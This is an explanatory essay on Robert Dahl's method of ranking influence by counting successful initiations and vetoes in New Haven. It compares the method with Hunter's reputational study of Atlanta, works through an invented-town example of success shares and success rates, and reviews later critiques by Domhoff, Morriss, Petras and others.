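# Counting initiations, vetoes and successes to rank influence over decisions

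## What question was the counting of wins meant to answer?

Counting wins is a method of measuring political influence that American political scientists developed in the 1950s and early 1960s. The researcher chooses a number of public decisions and uses interviews, documents and observation to find out who made the proposals that passed, who blocked other people's proposals, and whose proposals failed. Adding up each person's results gives a ranking. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale University, published the best-known ranking of this kind, covering Yale's home city of New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961).

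*Who Governs?* asks who decides what New Haven does when its citizens have equal votes but unequal means of influencing officials between elections. Most adults in the city had the right to vote, and the elections were honest apart from some tampering with absentee ballots. Wealth and income were much less equal. In 1957 the fifty largest property owners, fewer than one taxpayer in 1,600, held nearly a third of the assessed value of the city's real estate. In 1949 more than one family in five had lived on less than $1,000 a year, while one in forty had $10,000 or more.

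Dahl found several existing answers. Some writers held that competing parties governed with the voters' consent, others that interest groups governed, and others gave more weight to the skill of individual politicians. He most wanted to test a gloomier answer, that a social and economic elite runs things behind a democratic front. Its strongest recent support came from a study of Atlanta.

### Hunter's ranking of Atlanta's leaders

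Floyd Hunter came to sociology from social work. He ran a neighbourhood club for poor boys in Atlanta until 1948, when he lost the job after letting the presidential candidate Henry Wallace give a speech against segregation in the agency's building. He then went to graduate school and returned to the city to find out where its policies came from. He published his findings in *Community Power Structure* (1953), which disguised Atlanta as "Regional City".

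The sociologist William Domhoff describes Hunter's method in *Atlanta*, a defence of Hunter. Hunter collected lists naming 175 leading people in business, government, civic work and high society. Fourteen professionals who knew the city well picked out those they thought most important, and Hunter kept the forty with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of them. Among other things, he asked them to imagine a project that needed a decision by leaders whom nearly everyone would accept, and to say which ten of the forty they would choose. He based his ranking on their answers. Scholars came to call this the reputational method, since it records what well-placed people believe about one another's power.

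Most of the people Hunter interviewed believed that a small number of men held power in Atlanta, and they mainly named owners, top executives and corporate lawyers. These men lived in the same neighbourhood, belonged to the same clubs and sat on one another's boards. A majority ranked the chairman of Coca-Cola first for power, but when Hunter asked who should head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 named the chairman of Georgia Power & Light. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to his subordinates, so Hunter's informants did not expect the man they ranked first to use his power the most in Atlanta.

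Hunter also traced the usual path of a policy. Friends tried out an idea over lunch or at a social club, then sounded out other circles of businessmen. If it still looked good, they took it to one of two private discussion groups, the "49 club" and the "101 club", where members might form a committee, consider who should present it to the public, or plant a story in the newspaper. They often dropped an idea at this stage if they expected resistance. The Chamber of Commerce or a civic organisation proposed the policy openly only after the main choices had been made. The businessmen also agreed on what mattered, with 23 of 26 naming a downtown association's plan for growth as one of the city's two major issues. Black leaders named schools and housing.

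### Dahl's objections

Dahl and his allies, whom later writers call pluralists because they thought many groups, not one, held power in American cities, disputed both the method and the picture. Nelson Polsby, Dahl's student, was perhaps the most persistent. *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* (2005), a study of fights over rebuilding in Pittsburgh, reports his argument that asking people whom they believe to be powerful cannot show who influenced a particular decision. Businessmen reputed to be powerful may disagree about a redevelopment scheme, or may lack the time to study it and take a position.

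That is a good reason not to treat a reputation as proof of influence, but reputations can still be evidence. M. Kent Jennings, a pluralist political scientist, studied Atlanta again and published his results in 1964. His informants' lists included 23 of the top 27 people from Hunter's study. He also looked at who had taken part in actual decisions, and concluded that most of the people with a reputation for power did have influence in one or more fields of policy. Domhoff calls this a complete vindication of Hunter. It does vindicate the method as a way of finding influential people, but "one or more" doesn't specify which fields, a gap Dahl had already complained about.

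Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) starts from the intuitive definition that A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. If a man on a street corner silently commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do, he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he orders them to turn at a junction where most cars go straight ahead, and they turn. Applying the definition therefore requires comparing what people did with what they would have done otherwise.

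Dahl thought it was true but not very useful to say that the President has power over Congress. A fuller statement would include the base of that power (such as patronage), the means by which the President uses it (such as promising a judgeship), its amount, which Dahl expressed as a difference between two probabilities, and its scope. Scope is the range of responses that A can bring about in B, such as passing a tax bill or letting a veto stand. Without a scope, two people's power may not be comparable. Dahl gave the example of getting his son to take a bath every evening and brush his teeth, while his neighbour gets his own son to serve him breakfast in bed. Dahl controls two responses and his neighbour controls one, but there is no general scale for deciding that the two count for more than the one. Researchers have to decide which responses to treat as alike, based on the purpose of their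 research.

Dahl applied this to the question about choosing ten names from forty. He did not name Hunter, but he quoted the question and referred to "Regional City", Hunter's name for Atlanta. Hunter's informants had answered about leaders in general. If he had asked separately about local taxes, schools and bringing a new industry to town, he might have got the same ten names each time, or three quite different sets. The same names would point to a small group that dominates nearly everything, and different names to specialists with no common leadership. Hunter's ranking is consistent with both, so it does not show which kind of city Atlanta was.

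An example in the same article shows that this matters in practice. Dahl and two colleagues had ranked 34 United States senators by how closely the Senate's decisions between 1946 and 1954 matched their votes, once for foreign policy and once for taxes and the economy. Of the twelve senators in the top group on taxes and the economy, six were in the bottom group on foreign policy and only three were in the top group on both. Roll-call votes are a rough guide to influence, but on this evidence a single list of "powerful senators" would have misled anyone who wanted to know who shaped foreign policy.

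Domhoff points out in Hunter's defense that Hunter wrote that he doubted whether power formed a single pyramid in a city of Atlanta's size. Hunter described overlapping crowds of businessmen, in which bankers led on one issue and utility men on another. Dahl's complaint about a "pyramidal" structure therefore fits Hunter's ranking better than it fits the rest of his book. But the remark about bankers and utility men is a claim about scope, and a question that does not mention scope cannot test it.

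Dahl's other complaint was that claims of elite rule are too easy to protect from evidence. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) he observed that many people believe that "they" run things: the old families, the bankers, the party boss behind the scenes. If a town's visible leaders do not form a ruling elite, a believer can say that hidden leaders stand behind them. If the hidden leaders do not rule either, the believer can say that others stand behind those, and so on without end. To avoid this, a researcher can name the supposed rulers in advance, find decisions on which they and other people disagreed, and see who got their way.

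By that standard Dahl thought the existing work had failed. In a passage quoted by Domhoff, he called it "remarkable and indeed astounding" that neither Hunter nor C. Wright Mills, whose book *The Power Elite* (1956) made a similar argument about the whole country, had seriously tried to test his main hypothesis on an array of specific cases. Domhoff thinks Dahl thereby turned an argument about who holds power into one about method. Domhoff is partly right, and Dahl's charge is also a little unfair to Hunter, who did look into the origins of Atlanta's urban renewal programme. According to *Contentious Urban Redevelopment*, Hunter found that nine top businessmen and four government officials and other professionals had laid its groundwork before a broader official committee existed. But this was a single case, and it concerned physical growth, the subject Atlanta's businessmen cared and agreed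 about most, so it was where they were most likely to dominate.

### New Haven and its decisions

Dahl ran the test in New Haven. Until about 1840, a small patrician elite there had openly held the wealth, the education, the leading positions in the church and the public offices. Industrialists then took over the wealth and the offices, followed in office by politicians from immigrant families, whose great asset was their popularity with voters. By the 1950s rich men seldom held high office. If they still ruled, they had to be doing it out of sight, which was what people meant when they said that the "real" leaders were not the elected ones.

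The groups most likely to be suspected of running the city were its leading businessmen, whom Dahl called the Economic Notables, and the families at the top of its society, whom he called the Social Notables. The other possibility was the elected politicians, especially Richard Lee, who won the mayoralty in 1953 and made rebuilding the city his main project. Dahl followed influence in three issue-areas, his term for fields of policy within which decisions are comparable: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations for office. He applied the idea of scope by listing the leaders in each area separately, so that anybody could check whether the same names appeared on all three lists.

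To draw up the lists, Dahl and his students had to reconstruct the decisions. Dahl's 1957 article shows why with the example of a company president who announces new policies, with which his top officials comply at once. He seems to run the firm, until an investigator learns that the head of the sales department had suggested every one of those policies to him beforehand. Power has to come before the response to it, so the order of events matters, and the public part of a decision usually begins late. In New Haven, Mayor Lee, his development administrator and the director of the redevelopment authority drew up the redevelopment plan in secret, tried it out on business leaders, and only then set up citizens' committees to carry out its parts. This procedure closely resembles the one Hunter had described in Atlanta, except that in New Haven the secret discussions took place among officials.

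The evidence included 46 long interviews with people who had taken part in significant decisions, many of them conducted by Dahl's graduate students, according to David Mayhew's memoir of his colleague, *Robert A. Dahl* (2017). Dahl himself wrote of fifty interviews. Students in his seminar prepared detailed studies of particular events. Dahl also supervised three sample surveys and used voting returns, city directories and other records that went back more than a century.

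From this material Dahl could say who had successfully initiated or vetoed proposals, which he called direct influence. Ordinary voters have indirect influence when an elected leader shapes his policies to suit them, and Dahl thought most citizens had a moderate amount of it. Counting initiations and vetoes measures only direct influence, and it was one of six working measures of influence in the book, as David Baldwin points out in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, although critics have written about it and almost entirely ignored the other five.

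Dahl did not expect the count alone to answer the question in his title. Once he knew who the leaders were in each issue-area, he still had to find out what parts of society they came from, whether they agreed on aims, and how they settled their disagreements. He considered five possible arrangements: the Economic Notables might covertly coordinate everything, an elected chief executive might hold a grand coalition together, a group of chieftains might bargain as near-equals, or each issue-area might have its own rulers, who either avoided one another or fought. Finding the same businessmen at the top of all three lists would have been strong evidence of covert control by the Economic Notables. Different names would have been evidence against it, but would not by themselves have shown which of the other four arrangements was right.

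Like Dahl, the political scientist Edward Banfield, who studied how Chicago made its decisions in the same decade, looked for the people who had started or stopped particular proposals. His results show that the method could identify businessmen as readily as mayors. *Contentious Urban Redevelopment* reports that in Banfield's account of the Fort Dearborn project, a scheme to redevelop a hundred acres of the city, corporate executives were the main force behind it. But they had to use political capital to win over other members of the elite, who stood to gain little from the scheme, and Banfield concluded that putting a plan on the agenda and getting it carried out are different processes.

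## How were initiations, vetoes and defeats turned into a ranking?

Once Dahl and his students had reconstructed the decisions they studied, they had accounts of who had suggested what and who had objected. They still needed a rule for turning these accounts into a list of the most influential people. *Who Governs?* contains two statements of this rule. Steven Lukes, a sociologist who thought Dahl's way of finding power was too narrow, quotes both in *Power* (2005). His quotations are useful because short summaries of the rule leave out details that change the results.

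On page 66, Dahl gives a looser statement, a "rough test" of a person's influence, whether open or behind the scenes. The test is how often the person pushes through an important policy that others oppose, vetoes a policy that someone else initiated, or "initiates a policy where no opposition appears".

The working procedure is on page 336, in an appendix on how to define and measure influence. For a single issue-area it goes like this:

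1. For each decision, the researcher finds out who initiated the alternative that finally passed, who vetoed an alternative that someone else had initiated, and who proposed an alternative that failed.
2. He enters each initiation and each veto as a success for the person responsible, and each failed proposal as a defeat.
3. He adds up everyone's successes.
4. He divides each person's successes by that total, and treats the people with the largest fractions as the most influential.

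Dahl's phrase for the last step is "the greatest proportion of successes out of the total number of successes". The total must mean the successes of all the participants together, because if it meant only the person's own, everybody with at least one success would score 100%. The proportion is therefore a person's share of everyone's successes, not the fraction of that person's own attempts that succeeded.

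To write this down, let $s_i$ be participant $i$'s successes and $d_i$ the same participant's defeats, with $n$ participants in all. Then:

$$\text{success share}_i = \frac{s_i}{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n} \qquad\qquad \text{success rate}_i = \frac{s_i}{s_i + d_i}$$

Dahl ranked people by success share. Everyone in an issue-area has the same denominator, so counting successes would have given the same order. The division only matters for comparing issue-areas, since four successes out of seven is a much larger share than four out of forty.

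Dahl recorded defeats, so he could have calculated a success rate, or winning percentage, but the ranking on page 336 doesn't use one. In the introduction to his second edition, Lukes writes that Dahl and his allies measured power by finding out how frequently people win and lose. Someone who read only that sentence would expect a rate.

The two statements of the rule, on pages 66 and 336, don't quite match. "Frequently", on page 66, could mean either the number of times a person succeeds or the share of attempts that succeed, and the meaning is clear only from page 336. The rule on page 66 also requires a policy to be "important" if it passed over opposition, a condition missing from the procedure on page 336. Page 66 lists opposed and unopposed initiations separately, but page 336 combines them, so each adds one success to a person's score.

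### Six proposals in an invented town

Suppose a town has four participants in its public decisions: a Mayor, a Planner who works for the town, a Merchant, and a group of Parents who always act together. In one year they deal with six proposals, all in the same issue-area for simplicity.

| | Proposal | Who proposed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Downtown plan | Mayor and Planner, jointly | Passed; the Merchant opposed it |
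| P2 | Parking garage | Mayor | Passed; nobody opposed it |
| P3 | Street fair | Mayor | Passed; nobody opposed it |
| P4 | Business tax | Mayor | Failed; the Merchant blocked it |
| P5 | Playground | Parents | Failed; the Mayor blocked it |
| P6 | Bus route | Planner | Passed; nobody opposed it |

P1 has two proposers, and here each gets a full success. This is the simplest way to divide the credit, and a later section covers others. The Mayor has four successes, made up of three initiations (P1, P2 and P3) and one veto (P5), and also has one defeat (P4). The Planner has two initiations and no defeats. The Merchant has one veto, and the Parents have one defeat and no successes. The successes add up to seven, although there were only six proposals, because P1 counts twice.

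| | Successes | Defeats | Success share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 4 | 1 | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Planner | 2 | 0 | 2/7 = 29% | 2/2 = 100% |
| Merchant | 1 | 0 | 1/7 = 14% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Parents | 0 | 1 | 0/7 = 0% | 0/1 = 0% |

By Dahl's measure, the Mayor is the most influential person in town, with twice the Planner's share and four times the Merchant's. But by success rate, the Mayor comes third, behind the Planner and the Merchant, who tie for first.

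The share roughly measures how much of what got done or stopped was a given person's doing. The rate measures how likely that person is to succeed when they try something. Dahl wanted to know who governs, and for that the share seems to me the better choice.

because a person who shaped most of what a town did has a good claim to be governing it, even if some of his proposals failed. The Merchant's perfect rate rests on a single veto.

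But a person can raise their share just by being more active. Suppose the Mayor makes ten more proposals, of which five pass unopposed and five are turned down by the council without any one person blocking them. The Mayor now has nine of the twelve successes, so the share rises from 57% to 75%. The Mayor's success rate falls from 80% to 60%, since there are now six defeats. By Dahl's measure the Mayor has become more influential, although the council now rejects a larger part of what the Mayor proposes. The Planner's share has dropped from 29% to 17%, even though the Planner has done nothing differently.

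A share of zero is also hard to interpret by itself. The Parents have a share of zero because they asked for a playground and lost. A retired banker who took no part in any of the six decisions also has a share of zero, but his success rate is undefined because it would be zero divided by zero. The defeats column distinguishes the two, so it is worth printing even if it plays no part in the ranking.

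### What counts as a veto

The rule counts vetoes so that people who mainly block proposals can appear in the ranking. Baldwin's one-sentence summary of the method mentions only those who successfully initiated proposals. Scoring the invented town that way would give the Mayor three successes out of five, the Planner two, and the Merchant none. The Merchant would then have the same score as the Parents, despite being the only person who defeated the Mayor.

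It matters a good deal what a veto is, and Dahl doesn't say, as Peter Morriss complained in a footnote to *Power in New Haven* (1972), his reassessment of the New Haven study. In ordinary political language a veto is a legal right, like a president's right to refuse to sign a bill. Dahl can't have meant only that, since few of the people he was interested in had such a right. Morriss took him to mean that one person, or at least a minority, prevents a measure from passing. He agreed that anyone who can do this is powerful, but he suggested that the natural opposite of successfully initiating a policy is successfully initiating opposition to it, and that perhaps this was what Dahl had meant.

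The business tax shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a council of nine rejects the tax by six votes to three after the Merchant campaigns against it. The six are not a minority, so they haven't vetoed the tax in Morriss's first sense. Whether the Merchant has vetoed it depends on whether those six would have voted against it anyway, which a researcher may be unable to find out. If they would have, nobody vetoed the tax, and the Mayor has a defeat but nobody has a matching success. The total falls to six, the Mayor's share rises to 67%, and the Merchant's drops to zero.

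If a veto means starting the opposition, the researcher's job is easier. The Merchant organised the campaign and it won, so the Merchant gets the success. This treats opponents the same way as proposers, who don't have to show that their plans would have failed without them. But it can credit the wrong person. Suppose a druggist wrote the first angry letter about the tax, and the Merchant joined a month later and persuaded four council members to change their minds. The druggist would get the success, even though the Merchant changed the result.

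This choice can change the ranking considerably. In the earlier example of ten extra proposals, if the Merchant blocked the five that failed, the Merchant now has six successes, the total is seventeen, and the Mayor's share is 53% instead of 75%, even though the Mayor's own record is the same. A defeat lowers the proposer's share only if the researcher credits someone else with causing it, so a vague definition of "veto" affects everyone's score, including the scores of people who never vetoed anything.

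Another question is whether someone can veto a proposal by doing nothing. Morriss mentions a bill to abolish hanging, introduced by the British member of parliament Sidney Silverman, that was heading for failure until the government rearranged the order of business so that it would pass. If the government had left the timetable alone, the bill would have failed without ministers having to speak or vote against it. Most people would probably say that a government that could have saved a bill and chose not to had blocked it, or done something close to that. But by the same reasoning, anyone who could have helped a failed proposal and didn't would count as having vetoed it, and in some cases that would include a large part of the town.

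In the invented town, anyone who blocks a proposal counts as vetoing it, whether or not they have a legal right to do so. The researcher is also sure that the Merchant stopped the tax and the Mayor stopped the playground, though researchers can rarely be that sure in real cases.

### Opposing something and losing

The Merchant also opposed the downtown plan and lost, but the Merchant's score doesn't include this. The definition on page 336 gives a defeat to someone who "proposed alternatives that were turned down", and the Merchant didn't propose anything. Proposers and opponents therefore both get a success when they win, but only proposers get a defeat when they lose.

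It is hard to think of a reason to treat failed opposition differently from a failed initiation. If the Merchant's failed opposition counts as a defeat, the Merchant has one success and one defeat, a success rate of 50%, and falls from a tie for first place on rate to third, behind the Mayor. Dahl's ranking doesn't change, because the Mayor and the Planner already have their successes for the downtown plan and defeats don't affect the share. This is an advantage of the share. Anyone using success rates must first decide how to count failed opposition, then find all of it, including the people who complained at a meeting and then gave up.

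The rule also makes a defeat depend on how someone objects. If the Merchant had tried and failed to stop the downtown plan, saying "don't rebuild downtown" would not have counted as a defeat, but saying "rebuild the waterfront instead" would have, because the town would have turned down an alternative.

A third possibility is that the Merchant loses the vote but gets the planners to move a road that would have run through his warehouse. The plan passed, so he has no veto and is credited with no success, even though he may have got everything that mattered to him. A researcher could credit him by treating the route of the road as a separate decision that he initiated. But then the number of successes depends on how finely the researcher divides the decisions, and dividing the downtown plan into ten parts would give the people who drew it up ten times as many successes.

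### Proposals that nobody opposed

Three of the six proposals passed without opposition, and they supply three of the seven successes. The Mayor gets as much credit for the street fair as for beating the Merchant over the downtown plan. Lukes sees this part of the page 66 test as a contradiction, because Dahl and the other pluralists otherwise insisted on studying conflict. Polsby argued that direct conflict is the closest thing to an experimental test of people's ability to affect outcomes. If that is the reason for studying decisions, a street fair that everyone wanted doesn't test anyone's influence.

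Lukes also observes, correctly, that neither Dahl's definition of power nor Polsby's requires conflict. This makes the unopposed clause easier to defend than his word "contradiction" suggests. Dahl's definition only requires a difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If a town has never held a street fair, and the Mayor proposes one that nobody else would have thought of, and people like the idea and hold the fair, then the Mayor has changed what the town does without overcoming any opposition. But if the town has held the fair every summer for thirty years, and the Mayor's "proposal" was to sign the usual permit, which any mayor would have signed, then the Mayor has had no influence.

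Each version of the fair scores one success, and opposition would have helped to tell them apart. Opposition shows that somebody wanted a different outcome and was prepared to work for it. This doesn't prove that the winner made the difference, since the council might have backed the downtown plan whoever proposed it. But without opposition, the researcher has to work out what would have happened otherwise from the reconstruction alone. Unopposed successes are weaker evidence of influence, so it is reasonable to want to see them separately.

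To see how the weight given to unopposed initiations affects the ranking, suppose each is worth a fraction $w$ of a contested success, with $0 \le w \le 1$. The Mayor has two contested successes (the downtown plan and the playground) and two unopposed ones, so the Mayor's score is $2 + 2w$. The Planner's is $1 + w$, the Merchant's is 1, and the total is $4 + 3w$. Setting $w = 1$ gives Dahl's shares. With $w = 0$, only contested decisions count, and the Mayor has 50% while the Planner and the Merchant have 25% each. The Mayor is first for any value of $w$, and the Planner is ahead of the Merchant unless $w$ is zero.

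The invented town is a mild case because its Mayor also wins most of the contested decisions. The ranking of a mayor whose successes were nearly all unopposed would depend almost entirely on $w$. This is likely for any official whose job is to bring forward routine business, since most of it passes unopposed.

Winning a fight may also take more resources than winning without one. To get the downtown plan past the Merchant, the Mayor might have used up favours that would otherwise have gone towards a new school. Dahl knew that his count didn't capture this. Baldwin notes that in the same appendix Dahl made a point of mentioning two forthcoming articles by the economist John Harsanyi on what people give up to exercise power. Dahl expected them to be a highly important addition to the analysis of influence, but they had reached him too late to use.

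It isn't obvious whether a success should score higher or lower when it takes more resources to achieve. The Mayor used up a year's favours on the downtown plan and showed that he could beat the Merchant. But a mayor who could have got the same plan with one phone call would surely be more powerful, and both would be counted as having one success.

### Dahl's other test

Dahl's 1958 test for a ruling elite uses a different standard from his count. As Lukes quotes it, the test requires the supposed elite to "regularly prevail" in a fair sample of disputed key decisions. This is a success rate for contested decisions only, including those in which the elite opposed something and lost.

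When applied to the invented town, this method gives a different table from Dahl's counting rule. The Merchant won one of two fights, the Mayor won two of three, the Planner won their only fight, over the downtown plan, and the Parents lost theirs. The Merchant's record gives little support to the idea that the Merchant secretly ran the town, and neither does the Merchant's 14% share.

But the two standards can give very different results. In a larger town, the mayor might initiate thirty proposals that nobody opposes and three that the leading businessmen veto. If the businessmen do nothing else, they have three of the thirty-three successes, or 9%, and the mayor has the other 91%. By the rule on page 336, the mayor is ten times as influential as the businessmen. By the standard of 1958, the relevant cases are the three disagreements, and the businessmen prevailed in all of them.

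Dahl mainly wanted to test the claim that a hidden elite rules, and a believer in that claim would not expect the elite to bother with the thirty proposals it had no objection to. The researcher therefore needs to look at the other three, though they may be too few to be a fair sample. Someone defending the share could say that running a town consists mostly of getting thirty things done, which is a fair answer if the question is who is responsible for most of what the town does.

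## What did the counts show in New Haven?

In each of the three issue-areas he studied, Dahl found that very few people had successfully initiated or vetoed anything. Mayor Lee and his officials led in redevelopment, and the schools also came within his coalition. The political parties fought over nominations separately. Leading businessmen were heavily overrepresented among the people who took part in redevelopment, but they seldom proposed what the city ended up doing. Dahl concluded that New Haven no longer had a ruling elite, and that its businessmen were one influential group among several.

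### Redevelopment, education and nominations

Most of the later argument is about redevelopment. According to Domhoff's *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Dahl argued that the mayor and his aides thought up new programmes and then persuaded businessmen, Yale and the public to support them. In this account, downtown businessmen could often stop a proposal that directly hurt their economic interests, but they seldom initiated proposals themselves. Domhoff disputes this, including the claim about who started redevelopment.

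If the account is right, the ranking follows, because supporting someone else's programme does not count as a success. A banker who spent three years on a redevelopment committee approving the plans that Lee's staff brought him would get the same score as a banker who had nothing to do with the committee.

The education ranking rests on eight decisions between 1953 and 1959. Suppose that a hidden group of businessmen settled half of all the important school questions. If the eight decisions were a fair sample, the chance that the group settled none of them would be $0.5^8$, or one in 256, so eight decisions are enough to expose a group that runs the schools. But if the group intervened in only one question in five, the chance of missing it would be $0.8^8$, or 17%. To detect the group, the sample would also have to include the questions it cared about, and the researcher would have to recognise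 its influence.

Lee won the mayoralty in 1953, so the education decisions come almost entirely from his time in office. In *Who Governs?* Dahl writes that before 1953 different leaders controlled different fields and mostly left one another alone. A group of chieftains then shared influence for a short time, until Lee built a coalition with himself at the centre. If that history is right, a count of school decisions in the 1940s might have ranked the mayor low. The education scores describe New Haven under one unusually energetic mayor, and Dahl didn't claim the pattern was permanent.

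Nominations were different because each party chose its own candidates, so a list of the leaders in nominations combines people who were working against each other. Dahl called them "rival sovereignties" who settled their differences in elections.

### Checking the scores

Every score depends on many small judgements about who proposed what, and the data that Dahl's project left in a public archive can't be used to check them. *New Haven Community Study, 1959* (Dahl and Flanigan, 1975) is a survey of registered voters. The researchers took names at regular intervals from each ward's voting list and interviewed people about the city's problems, its leaders, and whether they thought they could personally affect anything. Someone could use the answers to study how powerless New Haven's voters felt. It is unclear whether the sheets on which Dahl's team recorded the successes and defeats still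 exist.

The interviews are a better source for checking, and Dahl gave Domhoff access to the transcripts. Domhoff thinks they are some of the best evidence against Dahl's argument.

Second-hand accounts of the study can also mislead. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, describes its core as an effort to identify everyone involved in decisions in the three fields from 1955 to 1959, but the education count began two years earlier. The book itself has at least one inconsistency. Morriss notes in *Power in New Haven* that a total on page 131, in the chapter on redevelopment, doesn't match Dahl's figure of twenty-four for it on page 71. The slip is small, but when a count includes few successes, one or two entries can change someone's rank.

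### Many Notables, few successes

To measure businessmen's influence, Dahl drew up a list of Economic Notables. According to Domhoff, it included the president or chairman of any corporation whose property was among the fifty highest assessments in the city in any year from 1953 to 1957, and anyone with property assessed at $250,000 or more. It also included directors of any New Haven bank and people who sat on the boards of at least three sizeable firms. The list had 238 people. The Social Notables were 231 families that had attended the debutante ball at the New Haven Lawn Club in 1951, 1958 or 1959. Only 24 people were on both lists, about one in ten of the Economic Notables.

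New Haven had about 160,000 residents in 1960, or one Economic Notable for roughly every 670 people. If Notables had been no more likely than anyone else to take part in redevelopment, a group of 500 participants would probably have included one of them or none. In fact they were heavily over-represented, so their low score can't be because nobody asked them or because they weren't interested.

Dahl called it a paradox that people with so much money and standing had only limited direct influence on local government. Part of his explanation is historical. The old patricians had held several advantages at once, but by the 1950s these were divided among different groups. Businessmen still had their wealth, but politicians had won office through their popularity, and office gave them legal authority and control of city jobs. Dahl called this pattern "dispersed inequalities". Resources were still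 unequally distributed, but someone who was far ahead in one was not usually ahead in the others.

The order of events in redevelopment also helps to explain the low score. Lee's team had drawn up the plan before it set up the citizens' committees, so most of the initiating was over by the time many of the businessmen arrived. Lee seems to have wanted them because their support would make his plans hard to oppose. *Through A Glass Darkly*, Stone and Whelan's later assessment of urban political science, quotes his boast about his allies: "We've got the biggest muscles, the biggest set of muscles in New Haven". He said they were muscular because they controlled wealth and industries, represented banks, led the unions and were respectable. Their support was of considerable importance, but it did not count as a success.

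Domhoff argues that Dahl drew up both lists badly. Domhoff used membership of three social clubs to define the upper class and counted about 1,350 families, nearly six times as many as Dahl. For the business community, he traced shared directorships among firms with at least $1 million in assets. The resulting network included 54 of the 60 firms of that size and the five largest law firms. Of the network's 319 local directors and law partners, 56% belonged to at least one of the clubs. At the First New Haven National Bank, which was at the centre of the network, 24 of the 25 directors did.

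A wider definition of the upper class will include more businessmen, which explains some of the difference. But Domhoff's 1,350 families made up only about 0.8% of the county's population, so 56% is still very high. A debutante ball is also an odd test of social standing, since families without a daughter of about the right age had less reason to go. Domhoff's evidence that the business and social elites overlapped is better than Dahl's evidence that they didn't.

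Domhoff's definition of the business community has less effect on the scores, because an overlap between two lists of people doesn't show that anyone on either list won anything. Moving a name from one list to another changes the businessmen's share only if Dahl credited that person with a success. Yale could make a difference because Dahl treated the university's officers as a separate case, while Domhoff found that eleven of its trustees, officers and professors were directors of local businesses. If a Yale official had initiated a policy, Domhoff's definition would make it easier to count that as a success for the business community.

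### From the lists to pluralism

Dahl's conclusions depend on the scores to very different degrees.

| Conclusion | What the scores contribute | What else Dahl used |
|---|---|---|
| Few people have direct influence | Few people had any successes | The accounts of how each decision was reached |
| No single group leads in every field | Different leaders in different issue-areas | Leaders' social origins, and whether they agreed |
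| The Economic Notables don't secretly rule | The Notables had few successes | Interviews in which nobody mentioned a secret group |
| Most citizens have some indirect influence | Nothing directly | Election results and how leaders read them |

The method almost guarantees the conclusion that few people have direct influence. Suppose each of the eight education decisions had produced five successes, all for different people. Even with this widest possible spread, only forty people would have scored, or one resident in 4,000. Any count of a few dozen proposals in a large city will show that a tiny minority initiated and vetoed them, whether the city is an oligarchy or a model democracy. Dahl drew a curve of how direct influence is distributed, with a large mass of constituents at the low end and a few leaders at the high end. He presented it as a schematic diagram of what one would see if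 one could measure influence that precisely, so it isn't a plot of his scores.

The comparison between issue-areas is much more informative, because the same bankers could have headed all three lists but did not. According to Stone and Whelan, one of the study's main results was that influence was mostly specialised by policy area. The mayor was the important exception, since his coalition covered more than one area.

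But the scores can't show whether the leaders in different fields all came from one class and wanted the same things, as Dahl thought the patricians had.

Whether leaders agreed also mattered for Dahl's claim about ordinary voters. Elected leaders may try to please voters, but they also shape what voters want. Dahl reasoned that leaders could shape opinions fairly easily if they all agreed, because citizens would depend on a single source of information. If leaders disagreed and competed for support, citizens would hear more than one side. He admitted that direct evidence probably couldn't settle how much influence ran in each direction. His argument about competition fits the party contests better than it fits redevelopment, where the mayor had brought businessmen, union leaders and intellectuals into one coalition.

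Dahl argued from silence that the Economic Notables did not rule covertly. None of the fifty prominent citizens he and his students interviewed had hinted at a secret group, and several years of research had turned up no clues to one. He added that scholars and journalists had found out without much trouble about the other cities where businessmen were said to rule covertly, so it would be strange if only New Haven's businessmen had managed to hide it.

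This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but a weaker one against the idea that people in government openly knew whose support they needed. Domhoff found an interview in which Harold Grabino, a lawyer at the Redevelopment Agency, told one of Dahl's assistants that the First New Haven National Bank was "at the top of the power structure" and that nothing got done in town without its support. The assistant noted that this sounded like a quote from Hunter.

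Grabino's general claim is only evidence of a reputation, which Dahl had good reasons not to accept as proof. But he also gave an example. In one redevelopment project, the city generally meant to lease the land rather than sell it, but the bank wanted to own its site, and Grabino said it would. If he was right, the bank got its way on something it cared about. Whether that counted as a success would depend on whether Dahl's team treated the sale of one site as a decision.

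### Objections to the conclusion

The political scientist James Petras complained in *Aseptic Neutrality* (1970) that Dahl studied only issues that government officials decide. Most people care more about jobs, incomes and economic growth, and corporations make many of the decisions about those. Officials are bound to do well in a count limited to government business, because it is their job to propose things there. Dahl could reply that he was asking who governs the city, and that a count of government decisions suits that question. But then a businessman's low score shows only that he didn't run the government. Petras also called the decisions Dahl studied "minor details", which is hard to accept for a programme that rebuilt much of downtown.

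Petras also pointed out that the scores leave out who gained and who lost. By his account, Dahl mentioned only in passing that several hundred slum dwellers and a handful of small businessmen suffered directly from redevelopment, while corporations got developed land, good locations and a profit on their old property. These gains don't show that the corporations caused the policy, since people can benefit from policies they had no part in making, but they make it easier to see why the Notables might have been content to let Lee make the proposals.

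Morriss's reassessment gives more reason to doubt that the scores show pluralism. Dahl had written that "sometimes the Notables have their way and sometimes they do not", and that this was equally true of other groups, from Black residents of Dixwell Avenue to schoolteachers. *Power in New Haven* cites a critic, C. T. Burtenshaw, who replied that no decision-maker from 1950 to 1957 appeared to be Black. Morriss added that most of the important issues of the early 1960s concerned the treatment of Black people, such as busing and the integration of housing estates. He wrote that severe riots later in the decade showed how left out Black people felt, and that riots "are not usually part of a pluralist model".

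In Dahl's defence, he wrote that New Haven was a long way from political equality, and the riots came after the decisions he counted. A city can also have several competing sets of leaders and still shut out a large group of its people. But these points don't justify his comparison between the Notables and the residents of Dixwell Avenue. The scores are evidence that no single set of businessmen decided everything the city government did, but they don't show that every group had some successes, and if Burtenshaw was right, one large group had none.

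Stone and Whelan also find that Dahl's results give his theory only "quite limited" support. They say he assumed, without much examination, that the outcomes of decisions indicate power. On the role of officials, they say only that officials made the major *explicit* decisions.

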